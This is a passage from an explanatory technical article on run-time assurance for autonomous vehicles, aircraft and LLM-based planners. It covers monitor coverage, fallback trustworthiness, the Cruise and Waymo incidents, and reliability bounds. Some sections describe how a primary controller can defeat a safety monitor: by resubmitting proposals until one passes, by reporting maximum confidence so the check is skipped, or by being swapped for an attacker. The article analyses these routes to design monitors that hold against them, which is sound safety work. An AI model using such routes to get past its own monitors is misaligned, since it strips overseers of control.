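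The results changed when the team corrupted the images. In heavy fog, the network misread 29.3 per cent of images, and the monitor of image statistics let through only 1.2 percentage points of these errors. But it also rejected nearly all the images the network had read correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, but the fallback would then have to land the aircraft in fog. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor missed most of the errors, probably because this blur hardly changes the four statistics the monitor measures.

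The monitor of internal activity was the most selective on ordinary images, but it did badly on corrupted ones. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and this monitor caught fewer than one in sixteen of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network they monitor, so anything that disrupts the network also affects them. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and better ones exist. They conclude that the rate of false alarms is still too high for safety-critical use.

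### Why confidence fails when conditions change

A network's confidence is *calibrated* if the network is right as often as its score implies, so that 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Developers can train for this by penalizing the network when its stated uncertainty doesn't match its errors, but they can apply the penalty only to images they have. The training doesn't determine what score the network will give to an image unlike any of these, and the score may well stay high. If wrong answers score as high as right ones, no threshold can separate them.

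*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to locate the four corners of a runway and estimate the uncertainty of each location. On images similar to the training data, the uncertainties were well calibrated, if slightly too small. The paper warns against relying on them directly, because on unfamiliar images the network may be very confident and badly wrong. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) says that confidence also shares "every blind spot of the model it is judging".

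Valentin and colleagues check the network's estimates of the runway's four corners against the runway's known shape. The corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation involve only six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the estimated corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and flags the estimates if they are too far from those points relative to their stated uncertainty. To imitate a common mistake, the team displaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones, but this was the only kind of error they tested in this way.

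The check still relies partly on the network's own uncertainty estimate. A three-pixel error stands out if that estimate is one pixel, but looks normal if it is three. Some errors also fit the geometry. If the network shifts all four corners sideways by the same amount, the result looks like an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction, so the check finds no inconsistency. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors like this one, though an independent compass might expose it.

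### When the primary can try again

A monitor's error rate also depends on how many attempts the primary gets. Planners based on language models often generate several proposals and submit another when the monitor rejects one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly admits 5 per cent of bad proposals. If the primary submits ten bad proposals in turn and carries out the first to pass, the probability that one gets through is

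1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With fifty proposals it is 0.92. The primary doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen, as it only has to keep trying.

These figures assume that the monitor's errors on different proposals are independent. If the errors all have the same cause, such as one misread speed, the monitor either admits every bad proposal or rejects every one, and the risk stays at 5 per cent. If the errors never coincide, the risks add up to 50 per cent for ten proposals and to certainty for twenty. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are related could limit the primary to ten attempts and require an error rate of 0.5 per cent on each, which keeps the total risk at or below 5 per cent however the errors are related. Without such an adjustment, an error rate measured on single proposals is weak evidence of the risk from a primary that can retry without limit.

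### Certifying a set of actions in advance

Wan and colleagues propose that at each step, before receiving a proposal, the monitor should calculate a set of actions that it certifies as safe, meaning that each leads to a recoverable state. For the delivery vehicle, this might be every combination of steering and speed that leaves room to stop. The switch lets a proposal through if it belongs to the set and otherwise engages the fallback.

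The worst possible primary will pick an unsafe action if the set contains one. If the set contains none, the primary cannot carry out an unsafe action, however often it retries. The worst-case probability of an unsafe action, over all primaries, is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains at least one.

Over a run of T steps, this gives the bound

probability of a safety violation ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

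Here ᾱ₁ is an upper limit on the probability that the set at step 1 contains an unsafe action, and likewise for each later step. The last term, η, is the design-time risk, which is the probability that the engineers' argument for the fallback fails, for example because a gust is stronger than they allowed for. A violation can occur only if at least one set contains an unsafe action or that argument fails, and the probability of at least one such failure is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

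As with the classic switch, the argument does not depend on how the primary chooses its proposals, so the bound holds even if the primary inspects the certified set before choosing, or if an attacker replaces the primary halfway through a journey. A poor primary will trigger the fallback more often without raising the bound.

This requires a *no-bypass* condition. The primary must be able to reach the brakes and steering only through the switch, and its outputs must not be able to enlarge the certified set. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its check when the primary reports high confidence. A primary that always reports maximum confidence would never be checked. Using the primary's suggestions to shrink the set is harmless.

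The limits on each step's risk must also hold in every situation that any primary could bring about, which tests on the current primary's journeys cannot establish. Wan and colleagues prove what follows if a monitor meets this condition, but they report no experiment showing that a camera-based monitor can meet it.

Small risks also accumulate. At twenty steps a second, a one-in-a-million risk at each step adds up to 7.2 per cent over the 72,000 steps in an hour. Wan and colleagues avoid this by having the monitor track all the states the vehicle might be in. If that collection includes the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ, and the monitor certifies only actions that are safe in every state in the collection, the bound becomes Γ + η. The number of steps no longer appears in the bound, provided that the monitor calculates the set of certified actions exactly instead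 of testing sampled actions. Engineers have to construct the collection carefully, because combining separate 95 per cent ranges for thirteen independent quantities, for instance, captures all thirteen true values only about half the time.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar monitor for a simulated robot that follows a taxiway centerline. A network sorts each camera image into one of fifteen combinations of position and heading. The team used separate images with known positions to replace this single estimate with a set of combinations that includes the true one with a chosen probability. The monitor then allows only actions that are acceptable for every combination in the set.

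At 95 per cent, the robot was more likely to finish its run than with a monitor that treated the network's single answer as true. At 99 per cent and above, it failed less often but frequently got stuck because no action was acceptable for all the possibilities. The 95 per cent applies to one image at a time. Over thirty steps with independent errors, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one set omits the truth, although an omission leads to harm only if the monitor then allows an unsafe action. The team collected their images by placing the robot at random, but a moving robot encounters a different mix of positions. Scarbro and colleagues leave that problem to future work, so their monitor does not yet provide the guarantee that Wan and colleagues describe, which holds for any primary controller.

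### Two situations that look alike

Suppose that at dusk the delivery vehicle's camera picks up a pale shape on the road. It is either a plastic bag, which the vehicle can safely drive over, or a crouching child. The primary proposes to drive on. Wan and colleagues prove that every monitor in this position is subject to the limit

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

In this example, the symbols mean the following:

- ᾱ is the highest probability, when the shape is a child, that the certified set contains an unsafe action such as driving on.
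- β is the highest probability, when the shape is a bag, that the monitor refuses to let the vehicle drive on.
- δ measures how different the two situations look to the monitor. It is the largest difference that any yes-or-no test on the available information could show between them. If a test says "child" for 70 per cent of children and 10 per cent of bags, and no test does better, δ is 0.6. Identical information gives 0 and perfectly distinguishable situations give 1.

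When the shape is a child, the monitor permits driving on with probability at most ᾱ. When it is a bag, the monitor's information differs by at most δ, so it permits driving on with probability at most ᾱ + δ. By the definition of β, that probability is also at least 1 − β. So 1 − β cannot exceed ᾱ + δ, and rearranging this proves the limit.

If the two images are identical, δ is 0, and a monitor that permits driving on for at most 1 per cent of children must stop for at least 99 per cent of bags. If δ is 0.6, it must stop for at least 39 per cent of bags. To stop for only 5 per cent of bags while keeping the 1 per cent limit for children, the monitor needs a δ of at least 0.94. A better classifier cannot lower these minimum stopping rates, because δ already assumes the best possible test. A heat sensor might lower them, because it adds information.

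Looking for longer helps only if each look provides some information. For a simple model of sensor noise, Wan and colleagues show that δ grows at most with the square root of the number of looks. If the two situations differ by a tenth of the noise in a single look, δ is at most 0.5 after a hundred looks. At ten looks a second, that takes ten seconds, and a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. If the sensor doesn't register the difference, δ stays at zero however many looks it takes.

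Safe operation is still possible despite this limit, but developers have to handle the ambiguity in another way. They can exclude one of the situations in advance, for example by using the vehicle only on a fenced road that children cannot reach. They can also have the monitor certify only actions that are safe in both situations, such as steering well clear of the shape at walking pace. If no such action exists, the switch has to engage the fallback, which must be safe whether the shape is a bag or a child.

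## What makes a fallback trustworthy

The delivery vehicle's fallback can only brake. Braking seems safe when the monitor can't distinguish a bag from a child, but a car following closely might hit the vehicle from behind. Engineers call such a fallback "trusted", which may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Four meanings of "trusted"

Engineers may have proved the fallback correct for a narrow task, such as stopping before a stationary obstacle. The evidence is the proof and measurements showing that the real brakes, tyres and sensors match the model used in the proof. The proof applies only to that task, so a vehicle that reliably stops before obstacles may still block a fire station's exit.

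Another fallback may have *a long record without serious failure*. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the fallback has taken over in conditions like those it will meet. For a vehicle, that number is usually far smaller than the number of miles driven. The robotaxi company Cruise counted one pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, according to an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Almost all of those miles were ordinary driving, so they are weak evidence about how the cars behaved just after a collision. Even a clean record of takeovers may prove little if there were few of them. A fallback that fails one time in twenty has a 21 per cent chance of getting through 30 takeovers without a failure.

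Engineers also trust a fallback that is *simple enough to inspect*. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a parcel-delivery vehicle with five driving modes, one of which is an emergency stop. The component that chooses between the modes is a state machine, a program with a short list of states and permitted moves between them, which an engineer can check one by one. Inspection can reveal a rule that departs from its specification, but it is much less likely to reveal that the specification is wrong for a situation nobody thought of.

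Finally, the fallback may be *too weak to do the harm in question*. A cart that cannot exceed walking pace cannot hit anyone at 50 km/h. Developers of language models rely on similar reasoning when they pass flagged requests to a less capable model such as Claude Opus or GPT-5.2. To support this reasoning, they need tests in which skilled people try hard to make the fallback do the harm, since ordinary use may never reveal that it can. A weak fallback can still be inaccurate or behave badly in other ways. The cart can still run over someone's foot, and a model that is too weak to help design a weapon can still tell a patient to take the wrong dose.

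### A safe state within reach

To be trustworthy, a fallback needs a safe state to bring the system to. For road vehicles, this state is usually called a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the term's name, the remaining risk need not be minimal, and the standard disclaims any safety purpose.

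The definition affects which level of automation a company can claim. Aniculaesei and colleagues explain that a Level 3 system needs a driver ready to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state by itself. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a stopped car. A car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, until a remote worker helps it.

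The safe states a fallback can reach also depend on which parts of the system still work. Cruise's cars would stop in less safe places as failures became more severe. With a moderate malfunction, the car would pull over to a safe place at the roadside. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system would slow it gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

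Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot stop in its lane. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could head for the nearest emergency landing site. For fast fixed-wing aircraft, they suggest circling, which only gives people time to intervene. A developer who relies on circling must therefore also show who or what will land the aircraft, and that this can be done before the fuel runs out.

A fallback needs working sensors and actuators to reach the safe state, and the switching boundary has to leave it enough time to get there. If the fallback shares a computer with the primary controller, a crash in the primary may disable both. Mehmood and colleagues therefore suggest running unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash cannot bring down an operating system the fallback also uses.

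The fallback must also work in the situations where the primary controller fails, which are harder than average. Suppose a fallback succeeds on 99 per cent of all journeys, but all its failures occur in the 2 per cent with heavy rain. It then fails on half of the rainy journeys. If the monitor hands over control mainly in heavy rain, the fallback is only about 50 per cent reliable when it is needed, and a test on a random sample of journeys would badly overstate its reliability.

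### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing an intersection in San Francisco alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

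This second movement was a fallback. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and, for less serious impacts, moving to the outermost lane to get clear of traffic. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred. The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis is part of Cruise's filing, found that the software misjudged this location. It used tracking data recorded just before contact, when the car's laser sensors had a clear view only of the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the crash as a side impact and chose to pull over.

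A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. If the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent identified no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The car carried out the response its designers had specified for a side impact, and the pull-over might well have passed a test on an empty street. But the fallback used the same tracking data and map as the rest of the car, so errors in them affected it too. To show that a fallback like this one is trustworthy, a developer also has to test it with wrong inputs, such as a false impact location or a missing pedestrian.

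A side camera provided better evidence. It had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. A cruder check, which compared wheel speeds, ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software registered a malfunction and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check could help because it didn't depend on knowing where she was.

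Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath the car, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests the designers may have favored quick movement because earlier robotaxis had drawn public criticism for stopping and blocking streets.

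### One power failure, hundreds of stops

A power failure in the same city two years later showed that this criticism had a basis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that delayed answers added to the congestion.

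*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's disclosure that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, almost twice per car on average. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of cases, and somebody had to retrieve it in the remaining 64 or so. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, of a later city hearing mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to count stops as cars.

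One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to spend time moving another out of the way. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it concedes that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the outage itself.

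Waymo says the confirmation procedure had been "effective during smaller outages". A short stop by one car does little damage, and a company that studied its cars one at a time could reasonably have approved the procedure. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, about eight cars are waiting. A team that can help 20 at once looks more than large enough, because the chance of more than 20 waiting at a given moment is less than one in a thousand.

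Requests are no longer independent during a power failure, because hundreds of cars reach dark signals at the same time. If the team can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car. Waiting cars can also lengthen the queue by blocking others. Smith describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis, and remote workers may then need to free them in a particular order.

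To fix this, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the remote staff's work by relying more on the primary, so the company needs evidence that the cars cross safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence, but Waymo's account does not separate those that a person confirmed from those that the cars made alone.

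The remedy also covers only power failures. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. A developer with a large fleet therefore has to ask how many cars one event could stop, and where. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them.

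### People as the fallback

Both companies relied on people to sort out what the software could not. A person can often make sense of a strange scene, but needs time. Exponent estimated how much time an ordinary driver would have needed in the Cruise accident. It divided a driver's response into detecting something, identifying it as a hazard, deciding what to do and acting. From earlier research, it took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds as typical for an attentive driver and an expected hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. It then allowed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking from the car's speed, and considered three moments at which a driver might have reacted.

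| What the driver reacts to | Time left before the Cruise car hit her | Time to react and brake |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits the woman | 2.9 s | 3.1–4.2 s |
| She separates from the Nissan | 1.17 s | 3.1–4.2 s |
| She lands in the car's lane | 0.78 s | 2.2–2.8 s |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided hitting her. Software could have avoided it by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later than that. After the impact, an alert driver would have done better than the software. Exponent says such a driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

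These times apply to someone who is already driving. A passenger looking up from a book, or a remote worker who has just connected, must first work out what is happening and will usually take longer. Even a reaction of 2 to 3 seconds is too slow for the delivery vehicle in an emergency. At 15 metres per second it covers 30 to 45 metres in that time, more than its 27-metre stopping distance on a dry road.

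Aniculaesei and colleagues designed a fallback that does not depend on a person reacting in time. Their vehicle brakes automatically if the camera image is too blurred or if an obstacle enters a safety zone around the vehicle, which the software calculates from speed and steering angle. Only a human safety driver, who may be in a remote control centre, can then release the brake. The driver can steer the vehicle by hand, return it to full autonomy, or choose a limited mode in which it moves more slowly with a smaller safety zone. The team tested the design with a model car and with a full-size vehicle on a test track.

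A rule that only a person may release the brake would probably have kept the Cruise car still after its first stop. In the San Francisco blackout, the same rule could have made the queue worse, because every stopped vehicle would have needed a person before it could move. The person must also be reachable. Smith points out that if the outage had cut all wireless communication, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote help. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who sees the episode as a reason to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

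### When a takeover does more harm than good

Since a takeover can itself hurt people, a cautious monitor is not always a safe one. If the fallback would prevent the harm that the monitor fears, taking over is worthwhile when

p × H > c

Here p is the probability that the primary would otherwise cause the harm, H is how bad that harm would be, and c is the expected harm from the takeover. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop in traffic, the vehicle should stop whenever p is above 0.1 per cent.

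But c varies with circumstances. On a quiet street, a stop delays the passenger by a minute. During the blackout, the same stop could hold up an ambulance, and each stopped car made it harder for traffic to get past the next one. If that makes a stop 50 times as harmful, the threshold for p rises to 5 per cent. A threshold that suits a few dozen cars can therefore be wrong for several hundred. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and is now refining them to match its current scale.

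Needless takeovers are also hard to count, because a takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the primary would have done. A miss may at least end in a collision that somebody investigates. Waymo told the state regulator that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the remote help it received. A developer could estimate the number roughly by recording what the car was about to do when it asked for help and comparing that with the remote worker's answer. If the two agreed 99 per cent of the time, most of the requests were probably unnecessary. The other 1 per cent might still justify the procedure, since 1 per cent of 7,000 dark signals is 70 intersections.

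## From component tests to an estimate of risk

Separate tests of the monitor and the fallback do not give the rate at which a vehicle will harm people. That rate also depends on how often the primary gets into danger and on the harm from needless takeovers. A developer can combine all of these in one formula:

harm rate = D × (m + (1 − m) × f) + A × c

- D is the rate at which the primary produces dangerous situations.
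- m is the chance that the monitor misses one.
- f is the chance that the fallback fails after the monitor has detected one.
- A is the rate of false alarms.
- c is the average harm from a needless takeover.

The expression in brackets is the share of dangerous situations that end in harm, so coverage is one minus that share.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's network gets into a dangerous situation once every 10,000 km. The monitor misses 0.5 per cent of these situations, and the fallback fails in 0.5 per cent of the rest. About 1 per cent of the situations therefore end in a collision, or one per million kilometres. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every 1,000 km, and one needless stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, the total rises to 1.1 per million kilometres.

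Coverage depends on which primary is being monitored, so when the primary changes, coverage has to be measured again as well as D. The formula appears to save much testing because a developer can measure a coverage of 99 per cent with far fewer trials than a collision rate of one in a million, and because only D would seem to need measuring again after a change to the primary. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this reasoning "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

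### Measuring each term

In a simulator, a developer can measure D by letting the primary drive without a monitor and counting the crashes. On a public road the monitor has to stay on, which makes several of the terms harder to measure.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how to count misses and false alarms from driving logs. The developer records every check the monitor makes, with the software version and the sensor data, and later decides what the right output would have been. If the monitor let the primary continue, later events usually show whether that was right. If the monitor braked, the developer has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other road users would have reacted, and the result depends on the model used. In their hypothetical example,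 50,000 checks contain two misses and two false alarms. With so few misses, one wrong judgment would change the estimated miss rate by half.

The fallback's failure rate must be measured in tests that start in the states where it would take over. The harm from a needless stop depends on the surroundings, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three summary measures. *Safety gain* compares the monitored system with the same system unmonitored, *residual hazard* compares it with an ideal system that makes no mistakes, and *availability cost* measures how much the monitor's interventions reduce normal operation. Safety gain supports the claim that a switch reduces risk. A release decision depends more on residual hazard, which can stay high despite a large safety gain if the primary controller is unsafe enough.

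### Why the terms depend on each other

Some situations are harder than others for both the primary and the monitor, so their failures are correlated, and multiplying their probabilities underestimates how often both fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard, and that the primary and the monitor each fail in 10 per cent of the hard ones, independently of each other within that group, and never in the rest. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. The actual joint rate is 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

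Experiments showed that programs written by separate teams to do the same job could not be assumed to fail independently. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) show that pairing a primary with a checker has the same problem, although engineers had tended to trust checkers more. They point out that a checker's coverage has no definite value until someone specifies the primary, or at least a range of possible primaries.

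They also note that it is easy to make the mistake of weighting coverage by driving time instead of by the share of dangerous situations in each condition. Suppose the delivery vehicle's monitor and fallback have 99 per cent coverage by day and 80 per cent at dusk, and a tenth of all driving is at dusk. Weighting by driving time gives an average coverage of 97.1 per cent. But if half of the network's dangerous situations occur at dusk, the true coverage is 89.5 per cent, and more than three times as many situations end in harm as the average implies. If the network did unusually well at dusk, the average would understate coverage instead.

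Developers often measure coverage by deliberately breaking the primary, as Jäger and colleagues did when they reversed their robot's steering. Popov and Strigini trust such results when the artificial faults occur in the same mix as the real ones, for example when engineers expose a computer to a stronger dose of the radiation it will encounter in use. Nobody has a comparable way to produce a realistic mix of design errors, and a monitor that catches every reversed steering command may catch few of the mistakes a trained network makes.

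### When one channel may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought so much code could plausibly be claimed to have no faults, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor had to shut down). The other was hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might reasonably have claimed that its design had no faults.

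Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so they assign it a probability. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

Both channels can fail together only if the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The probability of a joint failure on a given demand is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails on that demand and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a property of the whole design, settled before the demand arrives. Once p_A and p_B are known, it gives no information about whether the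 demand is hard, so the two probabilities multiply.

If the simple channel has a 1 in 100 probability of being imperfect and the other channel has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound on the probability that both fail together is 1 in 100,000. If the 1 in 100 were instead the simple channel's failure rate, the two channels might fail on the same hard demands, and the only safe bound would be 1 in 1,000.

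The 1 in 100 roughly means that if comparable teams built 100 such channels by the same methods, one would contain a dangerous flaw. But every vehicle in a fleet has the same design, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the simple channel never fails in any of them, and a 1 per cent chance that it has the same flaw in all of them and fails on as many as 1 demand in 1,000. A regulator may find this harder to accept than a steady failure rate of 1 in 100,000 demands, though the average is the same.

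Assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lower their confidence in the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for faults common to both channels, for which they suggest 1 in 100,000. This doubles the estimate to about 2 in 100,000, and better channels could never bring it below 1 in 100,000.

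Littlewood and Rushby report a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't require an assessor to specify how the beliefs are linked. The assessor multiplies the two claimed failure probabilities and adds the doubts about each claim. For example, someone who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident of the same for p_B, can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

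### Adding the harm from needless interventions

At Sizewell, either channel could act by itself. In run-time assurance the primary does all the normal work and the monitor can only interrupt it. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to this arrangement:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂)

The first part covers misses. F_A is the rate at which the primary fails dangerously, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such failures. M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the primary and monitor share, such as a sensor, and c₁ is the harm from an undetected failure. The second part covers needless interventions. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that causes false alarms, and F_B is the rate of false alarms if it is. M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared parts, and c₂ is the harm from each false alarm.

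If P₁ is 1 in 1,000, the monitor cuts the risk from the primary's own failures by a factor of 1,000, until the risk from the shared parts dominates. The second part of the formula is the risk that the monitor adds. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a needless intervention would be serious, P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that F_B is small too. The formula has no term for a fallback that fails, because they assume that some larger system responds to the alarm. A developer using the formula for the delivery vehicle would have to add that term.

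Two aircraft incidents show the trade-off between the two kinds of error. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor received roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The readings were correct, but the monitor's designers had classed such rates as implausible. As its specification required, the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while.

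In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two of its four engines because the tanks feeding them ran dry while other tanks still held fuel. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel warning, but its warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given a much earlier warning and probably few false ones. They call a monitor perfect if it checks its chosen property correctly, but perfection in that sense would not have prevented this incident, because it doesn't ensure that the property is a good sign of danger. How well a property indicates danger varies from case to case, and engineers have to measure it as a reliability.

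### Can anyone estimate a probability of perfection?

Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is credible for a simple channel with a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and tests without failures. They admit that nobody has experience assigning such numbers. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection, and the channel has to be replaced.

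Failure-free testing is weak evidence that a program is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, note that an imperfect program that fails extremely rarely would probably also have a long record without failures. For an assessor with the least favourable prior beliefs, even an infinite number of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection.

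They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means a failure probability below some tiny value ε. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If ε is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that it never fails in that time, and for practical purposes it might as well be perfect. With p_B now the probability that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

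probability that both fail on a demand ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

With the earlier figures and an ε of 1 in 10,000, this is about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the original bound. Keeping it close to the original 1 in 100,000 requires an ε of around one in a million, and an assessor needs good reasons to believe that ε is that small.

A learned classifier hardly qualifies under either definition. Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier has some minimum error rate, and cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. Developers also have little against which to prove a classifier perfect. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that where developers have only examples and no written specification of safety, the monitor must predict from those examples whether a new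 input is safe. If the probability of imperfection is 1, Littlewood and Rushby's bound equals the primary's failure rate, so adding the monitor does not lower the bound.

Such a monitor may still prevent most accidents, but the developer has to show this by measuring coverage. In the delivery vehicle, the few lines of code that calculate stopping distance might well be perfect, but they depend on an imperfect network to detect obstacles.

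### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether improving a primary controller could make a monitor less effective. They used reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to train a neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved the network at five successive stages of training, as controllers C1 to C5. Their monitor used no machine learning and had its own laser sensor. It tracked objects ahead, estimated their relative speed and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to an object to stop comfortably.

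Each controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the team would have credited the monitor with preventing a crash that the car avoided by luck.

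| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default traffic** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
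| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

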